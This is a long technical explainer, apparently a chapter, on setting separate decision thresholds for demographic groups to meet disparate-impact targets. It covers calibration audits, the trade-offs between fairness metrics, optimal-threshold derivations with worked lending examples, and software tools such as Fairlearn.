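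Judging by Garivier's figures, the women's scores on the Adult data seem to have been about right, so the lower threshold was a preference. Lowering the women's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 added 68 women and about four net errors, so roughly 32 of the 68 (47%) were high earners and 36 were not. Calibrated scores between 0.4 and 0.5 should give between 40% and 50%. Another 417 women scored between 0.15 and 0.4, and about 118 of them (28%) were high earners, which also fits. One would expect the scores to be about right, since the regression used gender as an input.

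The cost formula puts a number on a preference of this kind. Rearranged, it gives C_FN / C_FP = (1 − threshold) / threshold. A threshold of 0.15 is the cheapest choice for an institution that considers missing a high-earning woman 0.85 / 0.15, or 5.7, times as bad as approving a low-earning one. At 0.5, the same institution treats the two mistakes as equally bad for men. Someone has to be willing to defend that difference. (Choosing thresholds to reach a given ratio at the lowest cost is a separate calculation.)

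Many institutions will need to do both. They can correct the scores first, measure the disparate impact ratio again with one threshold for everybody, and then decide how much of the remaining gap to close by giving a group preference.

### A calibration table for each group

An auditor can check this with a table like the one above, made from real cases that the developers did not use for training. For each group, the table covers narrow bands of scores around the current threshold and any proposed one. It lists the number of people in each band, their average score and the share who turned out positive.

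The share in each band is only an estimate. Its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people from that group in the band. Near 50%, this gives:

| People in the band | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

If 60 of 100 disadvantaged applicants with a score of 0.50 repaid, the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so this band alone is only weak evidence that the score is too low. An auditor needs about 400 people in the band to detect an error of five percentage points. Only 68 of Garivier's 2,897 women scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so finding 400 would take about 17,000 women, more women than the whole Adult file contains. With fewer cases, the auditor can use wider bands, but the answer will be less exact.

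Checking many groups and bands produces false alarms. Dai and colleagues used the true probabilities as scores, so the real calibration error was zero, but the largest gap they measured across dozens of overlapping groups was above zero at every sample size they tried. Among 20 bands, one will typically fall outside its 95% margin by chance. Several neighbouring bands that are off in the same direction are much better evidence of a real error than a single band.

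A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may have plenty of outcomes for scores above 0.5 and none for scores between 0.4 and 0.5, where a lower threshold would take effect. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and see how many repay. Decisions can also change outcomes. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) gives a medical example in which doctors treat the patients with high risk scores, the treatment works, and the scores then look too high even if they were correct.

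If the table shows a consistent error, the institution should *recalibrate*, which means using held-out data to learn a conversion from old scores to new ones. Platt scaling fits a smooth logistic curve, while isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Neither reverses the order of any two people, though isotonic regression can create ties. In Liu's tests, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. But how accurate the conversion is at the threshold depends on the data around it. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026) found that both methods made predicted risks of up to 0.5 match outcomes closely. A bank with a threshold of 0.75 would need to check the upper part of the scale separately.

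*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), which used simulated patients whose true risk was known, recommends recalibrating with a logistic curve and at least 500 local cases if the original training sample was small or the population differs. It advises against recalibrating if the model was trained on a large sample of the same population. It also found that the newest general-purpose models for tabular data did not produce calibrated risks from less data than a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

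If the scores are off by the same amount in every group, one conversion is enough for everybody, and the decision doesn't have to use group membership. Each group needs its own conversion and its own sample of cases when the scores are off in different directions. A group-specific conversion uses group membership just as a group-specific threshold does. For the bank in the example, the conversions would turn a score of 0.40 into 0.50 for the disadvantaged group and 0.35 for the advantaged one. Thresholds chosen on the old scale would then be wrong, so the bank has to recalibrate the scores before it sets thresholds.

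## Choosing which ratio to aim for

Once an institution can trust its scores, it must decide how large a gap between the groups it will accept. The usual target is a disparate impact ratio of 0.8, mostly because earlier studies and software use it. Other targets produce different thresholds, and some can raise the disadvantaged group's threshold.

### 0.8, 1 or the ratio in the data

The bank in the running example approves 60% of advantaged applicants and 30% of disadvantaged ones. If it keeps the advantaged group's rate at 60%, it must approve 48 of its 100 disadvantaged applicants to reach a ratio of 0.8, or 60 to reach a ratio of 1. It could also approve 40, for a ratio of 0.67. This matches the ratio in the true outcomes, which Besse and colleagues treat as the minimum.

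Aiming for 0.67 makes sense if the bank considers the repayment records a fair standard, and aiming for 1 does if it blames the gap in repayment on past unfairness or thinks both groups should get loans at the same rate whatever the cause. A ratio of 0.8, which began as a compromise between 70% and 90%, is harder to justify on principle. An employer may still want to reach it because US agencies have used it to decide whom to investigate, but that reason will weaken if the EEOC drops its guidelines, which Law360 expects it to do.

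The target also needs an upper limit. IBM's AI Fairness 360, one of the toolkits that Watkins and Chen examined, treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, so the test gives the same result whichever group is in the denominator. A bank that lowered t0 until the ratio reached 1.3 would fail the test because the other group would then be at a disadvantage.

### A ratio or a difference

An auditor can also subtract one selection rate from the other. For the bank, r0 − r1 is −30 percentage points. Ratios and differences can rank the same two employers in opposite orders. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths test, though hiring Black applicants at the white rate would add only five hires per 1,000 Black applicants. The second employer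 passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though the same change would add 170 hires per 1,000.

Comparing acceptance rates rather than rejection rates can change whether a lender passes a ratio test. If a lender accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, well above 0.8. But the lender rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, a rate five times as high. It could reject 21% of the second group, more than ten times the first group's rate, and the ratio of acceptance rates would still be above 0.8. The difference between the groups in the original example is eight percentage points for both acceptances and rejections, which is a good reason to report the difference alongside the ratio.

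Many models predict something bad, such as default or reoffending, so the software's "positive" class is the outcome that people want to avoid. An auditor who doesn't swap the classes will calculate the ratio of refusal rates rather than approval rates.

### Which groups and which applicants

With more than two groups, an auditor can divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate and report the lowest ratio, as Watkins and Chen describe. The choice of applicant pool can matter even more.

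*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had scored from how applicants played online games. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Across all jobs, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

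Pooling data across jobs or employers can hide any amount of disparity. If a firm recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, it could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. The official guidance on New York City's 2021 law on hiring algorithms nevertheless describes audits that use data from several employers.

Some hiring tools select from people who haven't applied. Raghavan and Kim give the example of a tool that searches a recruitment platform and shows an employer the ten best matches. The ratio may depend on whether the pool is everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications. When people do apply, a model can still pass in New York and fail in Atlanta because the applicants differ.

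The freedom to choose the pool makes the ratio easy to manipulate. A developer whose model selects too few people from one group can raise the measured ratio by adding well-qualified members of that group to the test data, without improving any real applicant's chances. An institution should therefore choose the pool and record its reasons before anyone calculates a ratio.

### From rule of thumb to design goal

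Raghavan and Kim object to using 0.8 as a target. The agencies that adopted the ratio applied it to decisions that employers had already made. The US Supreme Court noted in 1988 that it had served courts only as a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have also declined to treat it as the legal test. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio under 0.8 is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prove disparate impact in court.

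An investigator who finds a low ratio asks why the groups differ and whether the employer can justify the practice. A developer who optimises for the ratio instead tells the software to find the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. The low ratio disappears, and perhaps nobody asks what caused it. Some firms remove inputs and rebuild the model until it passes. Passing is weak evidence of quality, since a model that picked people at random would pass any test of equal selection rates.

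Group-specific thresholds are especially open to this objection because whoever sets them can get almost any ratio without learning what causes the disparity. They also don't change the ranking. If a recruiter sees the scores and calls candidates from the top of the list, those who passed because of a lower threshold are still at the bottom, and the ratio for interviews may barely change.

Watkins and Chen reach a similar conclusion by examining how the ratio is confused with the legal doctrine. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and warn of moral hazard, because a firm can present a passing ratio as proof of compliance and skip the expensive work of finding out why its decisions differ. They also show that the number has spread to other uses. A commercial tool for monitoring mortgage lenders uses 80% as a cut-off, although the main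 US fair lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule. Another toolkit, Aequitas, applies the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to false positive rates.

Recent papers on automated hiring still use the four-fifths rule as a reference point. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) extends the rule's 0.80 limit "by analogy" to measures of how well a hiring tool preserves the ranking of candidates, where that number has no history of use.

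### The case for the ratio

An auditor can calculate the ratio from only the decisions and each person's group. This is useful because lenders and employers don't see how the applicants they rejected would have done, and the ratio doesn't require that information.

The disparate impact ratio also doesn't use past outcomes as the standard. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in each group would do a job well, but biased managers gave good reviews to 60 in the advantaged group and only 40 in the disadvantaged group. A model that reproduced those reviews perfectly would have a perfect score in both groups on every measure that relies on them, including a true positive rate and precision of 100%, but its disparate impact ratio would be 0.67.

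Raghavan and Kim accept this argument and would keep tests of equal selection rates. They also want developers to report, before release, the model's overall accuracy, its accuracy for each group, and whether a given score means the same in each group. They add that passing such an audit should not protect a firm from later claims.

### Equal true positive rates and equal precision

An institution that does trust its outcome data can choose a target that uses it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equal true positive rates, under the name "equal opportunity". A bank meets this target if it approves the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. The bank in the example approves 96 of 120 in the advantaged group (80%) but only 24 of 40 in the disadvantaged group (60%), so it must approve eight more creditworthy disadvantaged applicants.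 If its scores are calibrated, fewer than half of the disadvantaged applicants who score below 0.5 would repay, so it must make more than 16 extra loans to reach those eight. The disparate impact ratio then rises above 0.76.

Hardt and colleagues compared several targets using FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge credit risk. Within each racial group, the threshold for equal true positive rates lay between the most profitable threshold and the one for equal selection rates. Their example assumed that lending is profitable at scores where at least 82% of people don't default. Under that assumption, the lender kept 92.8% of its maximum profit with equal true positive rates and 69.8% with equal selection rates.

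Equal precision means that the same share of approved applicants repays in each group. At the bank, that share is already 80% in both groups, so aiming for equal precision would change nothing. The bank would still refuse creditworthy applicants from the disadvantaged group twice as often as those from the advantaged group.

In other cases, equalising precision widens the gap in selection rates. A group with fewer high scorers usually has lower precision at a common threshold, and the obvious way to raise its precision is to raise its threshold. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) simulated a lender that gains 7 on a good loan and loses 3 on a bad one, which makes 0.30 the best single threshold. At that threshold, precision was 0.51 for the disadvantaged group and 0.63 for the other, with base rates of about 0.4 and 0.6. The most profitable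 way to equalise precision was to raise the disadvantaged group's threshold to 0.44 and cut the other group's to 0.08. With the score distributions in that simulation, this lowers the disparate impact ratio from about 0.71 to 0.41.

When Baumann and colleagues made the advantaged group ten times smaller, the most profitable common precision was 0.56. Approving everyone in the advantaged group would give a precision of 0.60, so the lender lowered it by refusing the group's best applicants, those who scored above 0.84, and approving all the others. The disadvantaged group's threshold doesn't always move in the same direction. With base rates of 0.58 and 0.60, it fell slightly, to 0.27.

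| Target | Usual effect on t0 | Disadvantaged applicants the bank approves (now 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.8 | Falls | 48 |
| Ratio of 1 | Falls further | 60 |
| Equal true positive rates | Falls, but less than for a ratio of 1 | More than 46 |
| Equal precision | Often rises | 30 |

### Why the targets conflict

A bank can't generally meet all these targets at once, and a little algebra shows why. There are two ways to calculate the share of a group that the bank approves and that repays: base rate × true positive rate, or selection rate × precision. Setting them equal gives

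selection rate = base rate × true positive rate / precision

Dividing the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the advantaged group's gives

disparate impact ratio = (ratio of base rates) × (ratio of true positive rates) / (ratio of precisions)

For the bank, this is 0.67 × 0.75 / 1 = 0.50. If it equalised both true positive rates and precision, the disparate impact ratio would be 0.67. To reach 0.8 with equal precision, the bank would have to approve 96% of creditworthy disadvantaged applicants, compared with 80% in the other group. To reach 1 with equal true positive rates, it would have to accept a precision of 53% for the disadvantaged group. The ratios for disparate impact, true positive rates and precision can all equal 1 only if the base rates are equal.

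False positive rates cause a similar problem. If both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 80%, the bank would approve 13% of the disadvantaged applicants who would default and 30% of the advantaged ones. The same problem was central to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts for American judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both claims could be true because the base rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

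Baumann and colleagues trained their own model on ProPublica's data and found that Northpointe's defence also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, precision was 0.92 for both white and non-white defendants, but at 0.15 it was 0.42 for white defendants and 0.50 for non-white defendants.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a study can hide this trade-off by reporting only one measure. Whatever its target, an institution should publish the selection rate, both error rates and the precision for each group.

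### Why calibrated scores don't settle it

Benger and Ligett show that even with good scores, a decision generally doesn't mean the same thing for every group. Their standard is *predictive parity*, which requires that the share of approved applicants who would repay be the same in each group, and that the share of refused applicants who would have repaid also be the same. (Some writers use the term for the first condition alone.) The bank in the example fails this standard because 23% of the disadvantaged applicants it refused would have repaid, compared with 30% of the advantaged ones.

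Even scores that are perfectly calibrated within each group usually give the groups different precision when the bank applies one common threshold. The threshold sets the lowest approved score, but precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, depends on the average approved score. Suppose the approved applicants in one group are split evenly between scores of 0.6 and 0.8, while in the other group a quarter score 0.6 and three-quarters score 0.8. Then 70% of the first group's borrowers repay and 75% of the second's.

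On FICO data, Benger and Ligett found that the most accurate decisions had a precision (the share of approved people who repay) of 91% for white people and 79% for Black people. Among those refused, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. Separate thresholds can equalise either pair of figures, but usually not both.

Benger and Ligett add a lottery to equalise both precision and the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. One group keeps essentially a threshold. In the other, the bank decides some cases by score and the rest by chance, at the same overall approval rate. As it decides more cases by chance, both figures move closer to the group's base rate, and the bank can stop when they match the other group's. On the FICO data, this produced a precision of 91% for both groups, and 23% of those refused in each group would have repaid. Accuracy fell from 88.2%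 to 86.8%. Black applicants faced a higher threshold than before, which raised their precision from 79% to 91%. The lottery applied to white applicants, so a lender using this rule would refuse some of them while approving others with lower scores.

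## Calculating the thresholds, with a worked example

Once a bank has checked its scores and chosen a target ratio, it can find the disadvantaged group's threshold by counting people. The usual procedure lowers that threshold and leaves the advantaged group's unchanged, as Besse and colleagues did for the women in the Adult data. Raising the advantaged group's threshold as well can sometimes reach the same ratio with fewer errors, and a bank with a fixed number of loans to give has to do both.

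### The one-sided procedure

Write τ (tau) for the target ratio, such as 0.8.

1. Fix t1 at the current threshold, for example 0.5.
2. Calculate r1, the share of the advantaged group at or above t1.
3. Multiply r1 by τ to get the selection rate that the disadvantaged group needs. If the group already has that rate, stop.
4. Multiply the needed rate by the number of people in the disadvantaged group and round up. Call the result k.
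5. Sort the disadvantaged group from the highest score to the lowest, and set t0 to the score of person number k.

Suppose that a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group, and that its scores are calibrated and take only five values. These counts are invented:

| Score | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 480 | 300 |

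With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves 400 advantaged applicants (40%) and 200 disadvantaged ones (20%), a ratio of 0.5. To reach 0.8, it must approve 0.8 × 40% = 32% of the disadvantaged group, or 320 people. The 320th-highest score in that group is 0.45, so t0 becomes 0.45 and another 120 people get a loan.

Because the scores are calibrated, the lender can expect 54 of the 120 people at 0.45 to repay and 66 to default.

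| | S=1, threshold 0.5 | S=0, threshold 0.5 | S=0, threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 200 | 320 |
| Approved and would repay | 320 | 160 | 214 |
| Approved and would default | 80 | 40 | 106 |
| True positive rate | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6% | 16% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 67% |
| Correct decisions | 765 | 788 | 776 |

Approving the 120 people causes 66 errors, while refusing them would have caused 54, so the change adds 12. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 77.65% to 77.05%, but false positives in the disadvantaged group rise from 40 to 106 and precision falls from 80% to 67%. The two groups' true and false positive rates end up close together by coincidence, because the procedure uses only selection rates.

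Any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.45 would give these 1,000 people the same decisions, but the choice could affect the next applicant. Someone who scores 0.40 would get a loan with a threshold of 0.36 but not with one of 0.45. Step 5 picks the highest threshold that works, so the lender approves no more people than the target requires.

### Tied scores and lotteries

In the example, the target happened to fall at the end of a block of tied applicants. With a target of 0.7, the lender would need 280 approvals, including 80 of the 120 applicants tied at 0.45. Approving all 120 gives a ratio of 0.8, and approving none leaves it at 0.5. To hit 0.7 exactly, the lender could choose the 80 by a lottery that gives each of the 120 a two-thirds chance, or rank them by a second criterion fixed in advance.

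Tied scores are common with some kinds of model. A decision tree with a maximum depth of five has at most 2⁵ = 32 end points, and therefore at most 32 different scores. Fairlearn's user guide notes that m different scores allow only m + 1 different thresholds, and that finer scores give its threshold tool more options.

A lender that uses a lottery should draw once for each applicant and record the result. Otherwise, the same person may get a different answer when somebody runs the program again. In the tests for *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Fairlearn's tool gave different results in otherwise identical runs because it draws random numbers when it makes predictions and nobody had set the seed.

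A lottery among people with the same score never puts a lower score ahead of a higher one, but some methods hold a lottery across a range of scores, which can. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) gives a lending example in which the rule equalises both true and false positive rates between groups. White applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, but the rule gave no white applicant that probability.

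Small and colleagues replace the fixed chance with one that rises smoothly with the score. A lender that only wants a certain ratio of selection rates can take the simpler approach of limiting the lottery to a single tied score.

### The thresholds with the fewest errors

We can find the most accurate pair of thresholds by starting with a single applicant who has a chance s of repaying. Approving this applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct decisions by s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

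Let N be the number of applicants, and let p0 and p1 be the two groups' shares of them. The lender wants the highest accuracy it can get while keeping r0 ≥ τ·r1. The standard technique is to add a bonus for closing the gap, at a rate λ (lambda) that is zero or more, and to maximise

accuracy + λ × (r0 − τ·r1)

One more approval changes accuracy by (2s − 1)/N in either group. In the disadvantaged group it also raises r0 by 1/(p0·N), which earns a bonus. In the advantaged group it raises r1 by 1/(p1·N), which costs one. After multiplying by N, an approval increases the total when

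S=0: 2s − 1 + λ/p0 > 0
S=1: 2s − 1 − τλ/p1 > 0

Solving for s gives the two thresholds:

t0 = 1/2 − λ/(2·p0)
t1 = 1/2 + τλ/(2·p1)

Now choose λ so that r0 equals τ·r1, which makes the bonus zero. Any other rule that meets the target has a bonus of zero or more. Since no rule has a higher total than this one, no rule that meets the target can be more accurate.

This holds only if the scores are calibrated within each group. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a threshold that reflects how much worse replaces 1/2 in both formulas.

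*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) proves that group-specific thresholds maximise accuracy under a limit on either the ratio or the difference between the groups' selection rates. It describes the solution as a series of swaps, in which the lender approves the highest-scoring disadvantaged applicants it had refused and refuses the lowest-scoring advantaged applicants it had approved.

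*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) derives the formula for a limit on the difference. Its thresholds are 1/2 − t/(2·p0) and 1/2 + t/(2·p1), where t corresponds to λ. This is the rule above without the τ. A longer version, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024), extends the result to unequal costs and other fairness measures. Both papers rely on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma also applies to the ratio, because r0 − τ·r1 is a weighted sum of individual decisions.

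### Finding λ

When λ is zero, both thresholds are 0.5. As λ grows, t0 falls and t1 rises, so the ratio can only go up. A program can therefore search by halving:

1. Start with an interval that runs from zero to a λ large enough to meet the target.
2. Calculate both thresholds and the ratio at the midpoint.
3. If the ratio is too low, keep the upper half of the interval. Otherwise keep the lower half.
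4. Repeat until the interval is very short.

Halving an interval of length 1 fifteen times shrinks it to about 0.00003. Each step requires only counting the people above each threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) puts the total work for n people at around n log n operations, far less than retraining a model.

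The 2024 paper contains misprints that matter to anyone programming this from it. The summary formula for selection rates omits the 2 in the divisor, which appears in both the definition just below it and the 2022 version. The printed search also takes half the difference between the ends of the interval instead of half their sum, and then keeps the wrong half of the interval.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, with target gaps of 4, 8, 12 and 16 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates. Across 50 random splits, the average gaps on test data were 4.0, 8.2, 12.2 and 15.8 points.

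### Moving one threshold or both

For the lender in the example, each group's share is one half, so t0 = 0.5 − λ and t1 = 0.5 + 0.8λ. Setting t0 to 0.45 gives λ = 0.05 and t1 = 0.54. No advantaged applicant scores between 0.5 and 0.54, so raising t1 to 0.54 changes no decisions, and the one-sided procedure already gives the fewest errors.

Now suppose that 50 of the 200 advantaged applicants at 0.70 score 0.52 instead. Refusing one of them adds 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04 expected errors, so refusing all 50 adds 2. The lender then approves 350 advantaged applicants and needs to approve only 0.8 × 350 = 280 disadvantaged ones. To reach that number, it approves 80 of the 120 disadvantaged applicants at 0.45, chosen by lottery. Each of these approvals adds 0.1 expected errors, or 8 in all. The total is 10 extra expected errors, compared with 12 if the lender only lowers t0.

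| How the lender reaches 0.8 | S=0 approved | S=1 approved | Extra expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower t0 only | 320 | 400 | 12 |
| Lower t0 and raise t1 | 280 | 350 | 10 |
| Raise t1 only | 200 | 250 | 42 |

Leaving the advantaged group's threshold at 0.5 is therefore a choice, and here it produces two more errors than moving both thresholds. There is a good case for accepting those errors, because moving both thresholds denies loans to 50 more advantaged applicants, 26 of whom would have repaid, and gives loans to 40 fewer disadvantaged applicants. An institution that adopted the method to help the disadvantaged group may well prefer to move only that group's threshold.

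Raising t1 alone reaches a ratio of 0.8 without approving any more disadvantaged people. Fairlearn's guide warns that its randomised thresholds can have a similar effect, which it calls "leveling down", where the better-off group does worse and the other group gains nothing. An auditor who sees the ratio improve should check which of the two selection rates changed.

Sometimes both groups do worse. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied Fairlearn's tool to a model that predicted loan defaults. The original model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, and the tool reduced that ratio to 0.97. But it also raised the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers really defaulted. The equality constraint was only part of the cause, because the tool was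 also maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters classified correctly, while the original model used its preset threshold. The study did not separate the two effects.

How much the two-sided rule helps depends on the sizes of the groups. One refusal barely changes the selection rate of a large group, so refusing its members is worthwhile only in borderline cases. By the formulas, t0 moves p1/(τ·p0) times as far from 0.5 as t1 does. With a target of 0.8, this ratio is 1.25 for groups of equal size and more than 11 when the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the applicants. In the latter case, the one-sided procedure is usually close to the best rule.

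Women make up a third of the Adult data, which gives a factor of 2.5. A women's threshold of 0.15, like Garivier's, would therefore be paired with a men's threshold of about 0.64. If the scores were roughly calibrated, lowering the women's threshold less and raising the men's modestly would have reached the ratio of 0.863 with fewer errors than keeping the men's at 0.5.

### When the software limits a difference

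Many tools let the user limit the difference between selection rates but not the ratio. A ratio limit can be converted into a difference limit, but the result depends on r1. If r1 is 40%, a ratio of 0.8 means an r0 of 32%, a difference of 8 percentage points.

The conversion fails if the tool also changes r1. In the version of the example with 50 people at 0.52, the most accurate way to bring the difference down to 8 points is to refuse those 50 and approve 70 people at 0.45. The selection rates are then 35% and 27%, which differ by 8 points as requested but have a ratio of only 0.77. A lender that uses such a tool has to recalculate the ratio afterwards and tighten the limit if necessary.

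### A fixed number of places

A university with 600 places, or a lender with money for 600 loans, can't approve more than 600 people, so giving more places or loans to one group leaves fewer for the other.

Let K be the number of places, and n0 and n1 the numbers of applicants. If r0 must equal τ·r1, the advantaged group gets

K / (1 + τ·n0/n1)

places, and the disadvantaged group gets the rest. In the original example, a threshold of 0.5 for everyone already fills exactly 600 places, 400 with advantaged applicants and 200 with disadvantaged ones. For a ratio of 0.8, the advantaged group should get 600 / 1.8, or about 333, and the disadvantaged group 267. So about 67 places change hands.

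The 67 advantaged applicants who lose their places have a score of 0.70, so about 47 of them would have repaid. The people who replace them have a score of 0.45, so about 30 will repay. The lender therefore expects about 17 fewer repaid loans than the 480 it expected before.

Reaching 0.8 this way adds between 33 and 34 expected errors, nearly three times as many as the one-sided change. With the one-sided change, the lender made extra loans to people who were just short of an even chance of repaying. With this method, each of those loans also replaces one that was much more likely to be repaid.

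The formulas for the thresholds stay nearly the same. A number m takes the place of 1/2, and the lender sets it so that the approvals add up to K:

t0 = m − λ/(2·p0)
t1 = m + τλ/(2·p1)

In the example, m is about 0.59, and the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.70. Both fall on tied scores, so the lender needs one lottery to pick 133 of the 200 advantaged applicants at 0.70 and another to pick 67 of the 120 disadvantaged applicants at 0.45.

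*A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes* (Arthur Junior, Yussif and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind with a target of 1. It sets each group's threshold so that the group's selection rate matches the overall rate, which keeps the total number of approvals the same. Under this rule, the lender would make 300 approvals in each group and have 25 fewer successes. Combined with a modified training method, the rule reached ratios of 1.000 on the Adult data, 0.997 on heart disease data and 1.171 on the COMPAS data. The COMPAS test set had only 344 people, so chance alone could push the ratio well away from 1.

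Institutions may also have quotas at several cutoffs, such as an interview, a shortlist and an offer. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) adjusts the scores themselves until the same share of each group falls below each chosen cutoff. The cutoffs can come from everyone's scores together, so that both groups meet a common standard, or from one group's scores, so that the other group has to match it. The second option resembles the one-sided procedure and can lose more accuracy when the two groups' scores are far apart.

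### More than two groups

The one-sided procedure also works for several groups, using the highest selection rate as the reference. If three groups have rates of 40%, 35% and 20%, the target is 32%. The group at 35% already passes, so only the group at 20% needs a lower threshold.

The most accurate rule has a separate λ for each group that falls short, and zero for those that pass:

threshold of group a = 1/2 − λₐ/(2·pₐ)
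threshold of the highest group = 1/2 + τ × (sum of all the λₐ)/(2 × its share)

Raising the top group's threshold can push its rate below that of another group, which then becomes the new reference. A program has to check for this after each step. This problem doesn't arise when the goal is exactly equal rates, and Zeng and colleagues prove that group-specific thresholds are then still the most accurate solution for any number of groups.

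Very small groups are a practical obstacle because the selection rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%, whatever its threshold. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* used a COMPAS test set with seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With every group included, Fairlearn's tool seemed to widen the largest gap for four of the six models tested on COMPAS and newer census data. When the study left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, the gap narrowed for all six. An institution should set a minimum group size before it runs the search, and review the decisions for smaller groups individually.

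### Software that searches for thresholds

The one-sided procedure needs only a sorted list, so a spreadsheet is enough. Several packages automate the search, but they use different targets, and some can't be set to 0.8.

Fairlearn's *ThresholdOptimizer*, for example, is designed to make the groups exactly equal on the chosen measure. By default, the measure is the selection rate and the tool picks the most accurate solution. For the lender in the original example, that would mean approving 40% of both groups. In addition to the 120 people at 0.45, the lender would have to approve 80 of the 200 disadvantaged applicants at 0.35, each adding 0.3 expected errors. The first step, from a ratio of 0.5 to 0.8, adds 12 expected errors, and the second, from 0.8 to 1, adds another 24. This increase is typical. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under the best rule, each further one-point cut in the difference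 in selection rates reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

To make the groups exactly equal, the tool usually has to choose at random between two thresholds. Fairlearn's guide shows this with a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital, adjusted for equal true positive rates. The tool predicts a return for every woman who scores above 0.110 and for a random 37% of women who score between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, it predicts a return for everyone above 0.104 and for a random 0.2% of those between 0.099 and 0.104.

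MathWorks' *fairnessThresholder*, a function in the MATLAB programming environment, accepts a range for the ratio, which is 0.8 to 1.25 by default. It uses separate validation data to look for the most accurate setting that keeps the ratio within that range. When scores are probabilities, it chooses a number ω (omega) above 0.5, then approves every member of the disadvantaged group who scores between 1 − ω and ω and refuses every member of the other group in that band. In effect, the threshold is 1 − ω for the disadvantaged group and ω for the other group.

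Both thresholds therefore move by the same amount, whatever the sizes of the groups, and the tool does not use a lottery to choose among people with tied scores. In the version of the example with 50 people at 0.52, it would refuse all 50 and approve all 120 people at 0.45. This adds 14 errors, compared with 10 for the best rule, and brings the ratio to 0.91.

On census data, MathWorks reports that the function raised the ratio for women from 0.74 to 1.00, well past the minimum of 0.8, while the error rate fell from 20.8% to 20.6%. The way MathWorks trained the model probably explains why the error rate did not rise. It used undersampling, which makes scores too high, so refusing more men corrected some mistakes. The function handles only two groups at a time. A user with 12 groups has to merge them into two, and the limit on the ratio then applies to the merged groups, so one of the original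 groups may still fall below it.

Two other packages limit the differences between groups' rates. Holistic AI's *Randomized Threshold Optimizer (RTO)* keeps the largest gap between any two groups' selection rates within a limit the user sets, and randomises decisions near the thresholds. The error-parity package from socialfoundations can constrain differences in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. It normally mixes at most two thresholds for each group.

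### Newer methods

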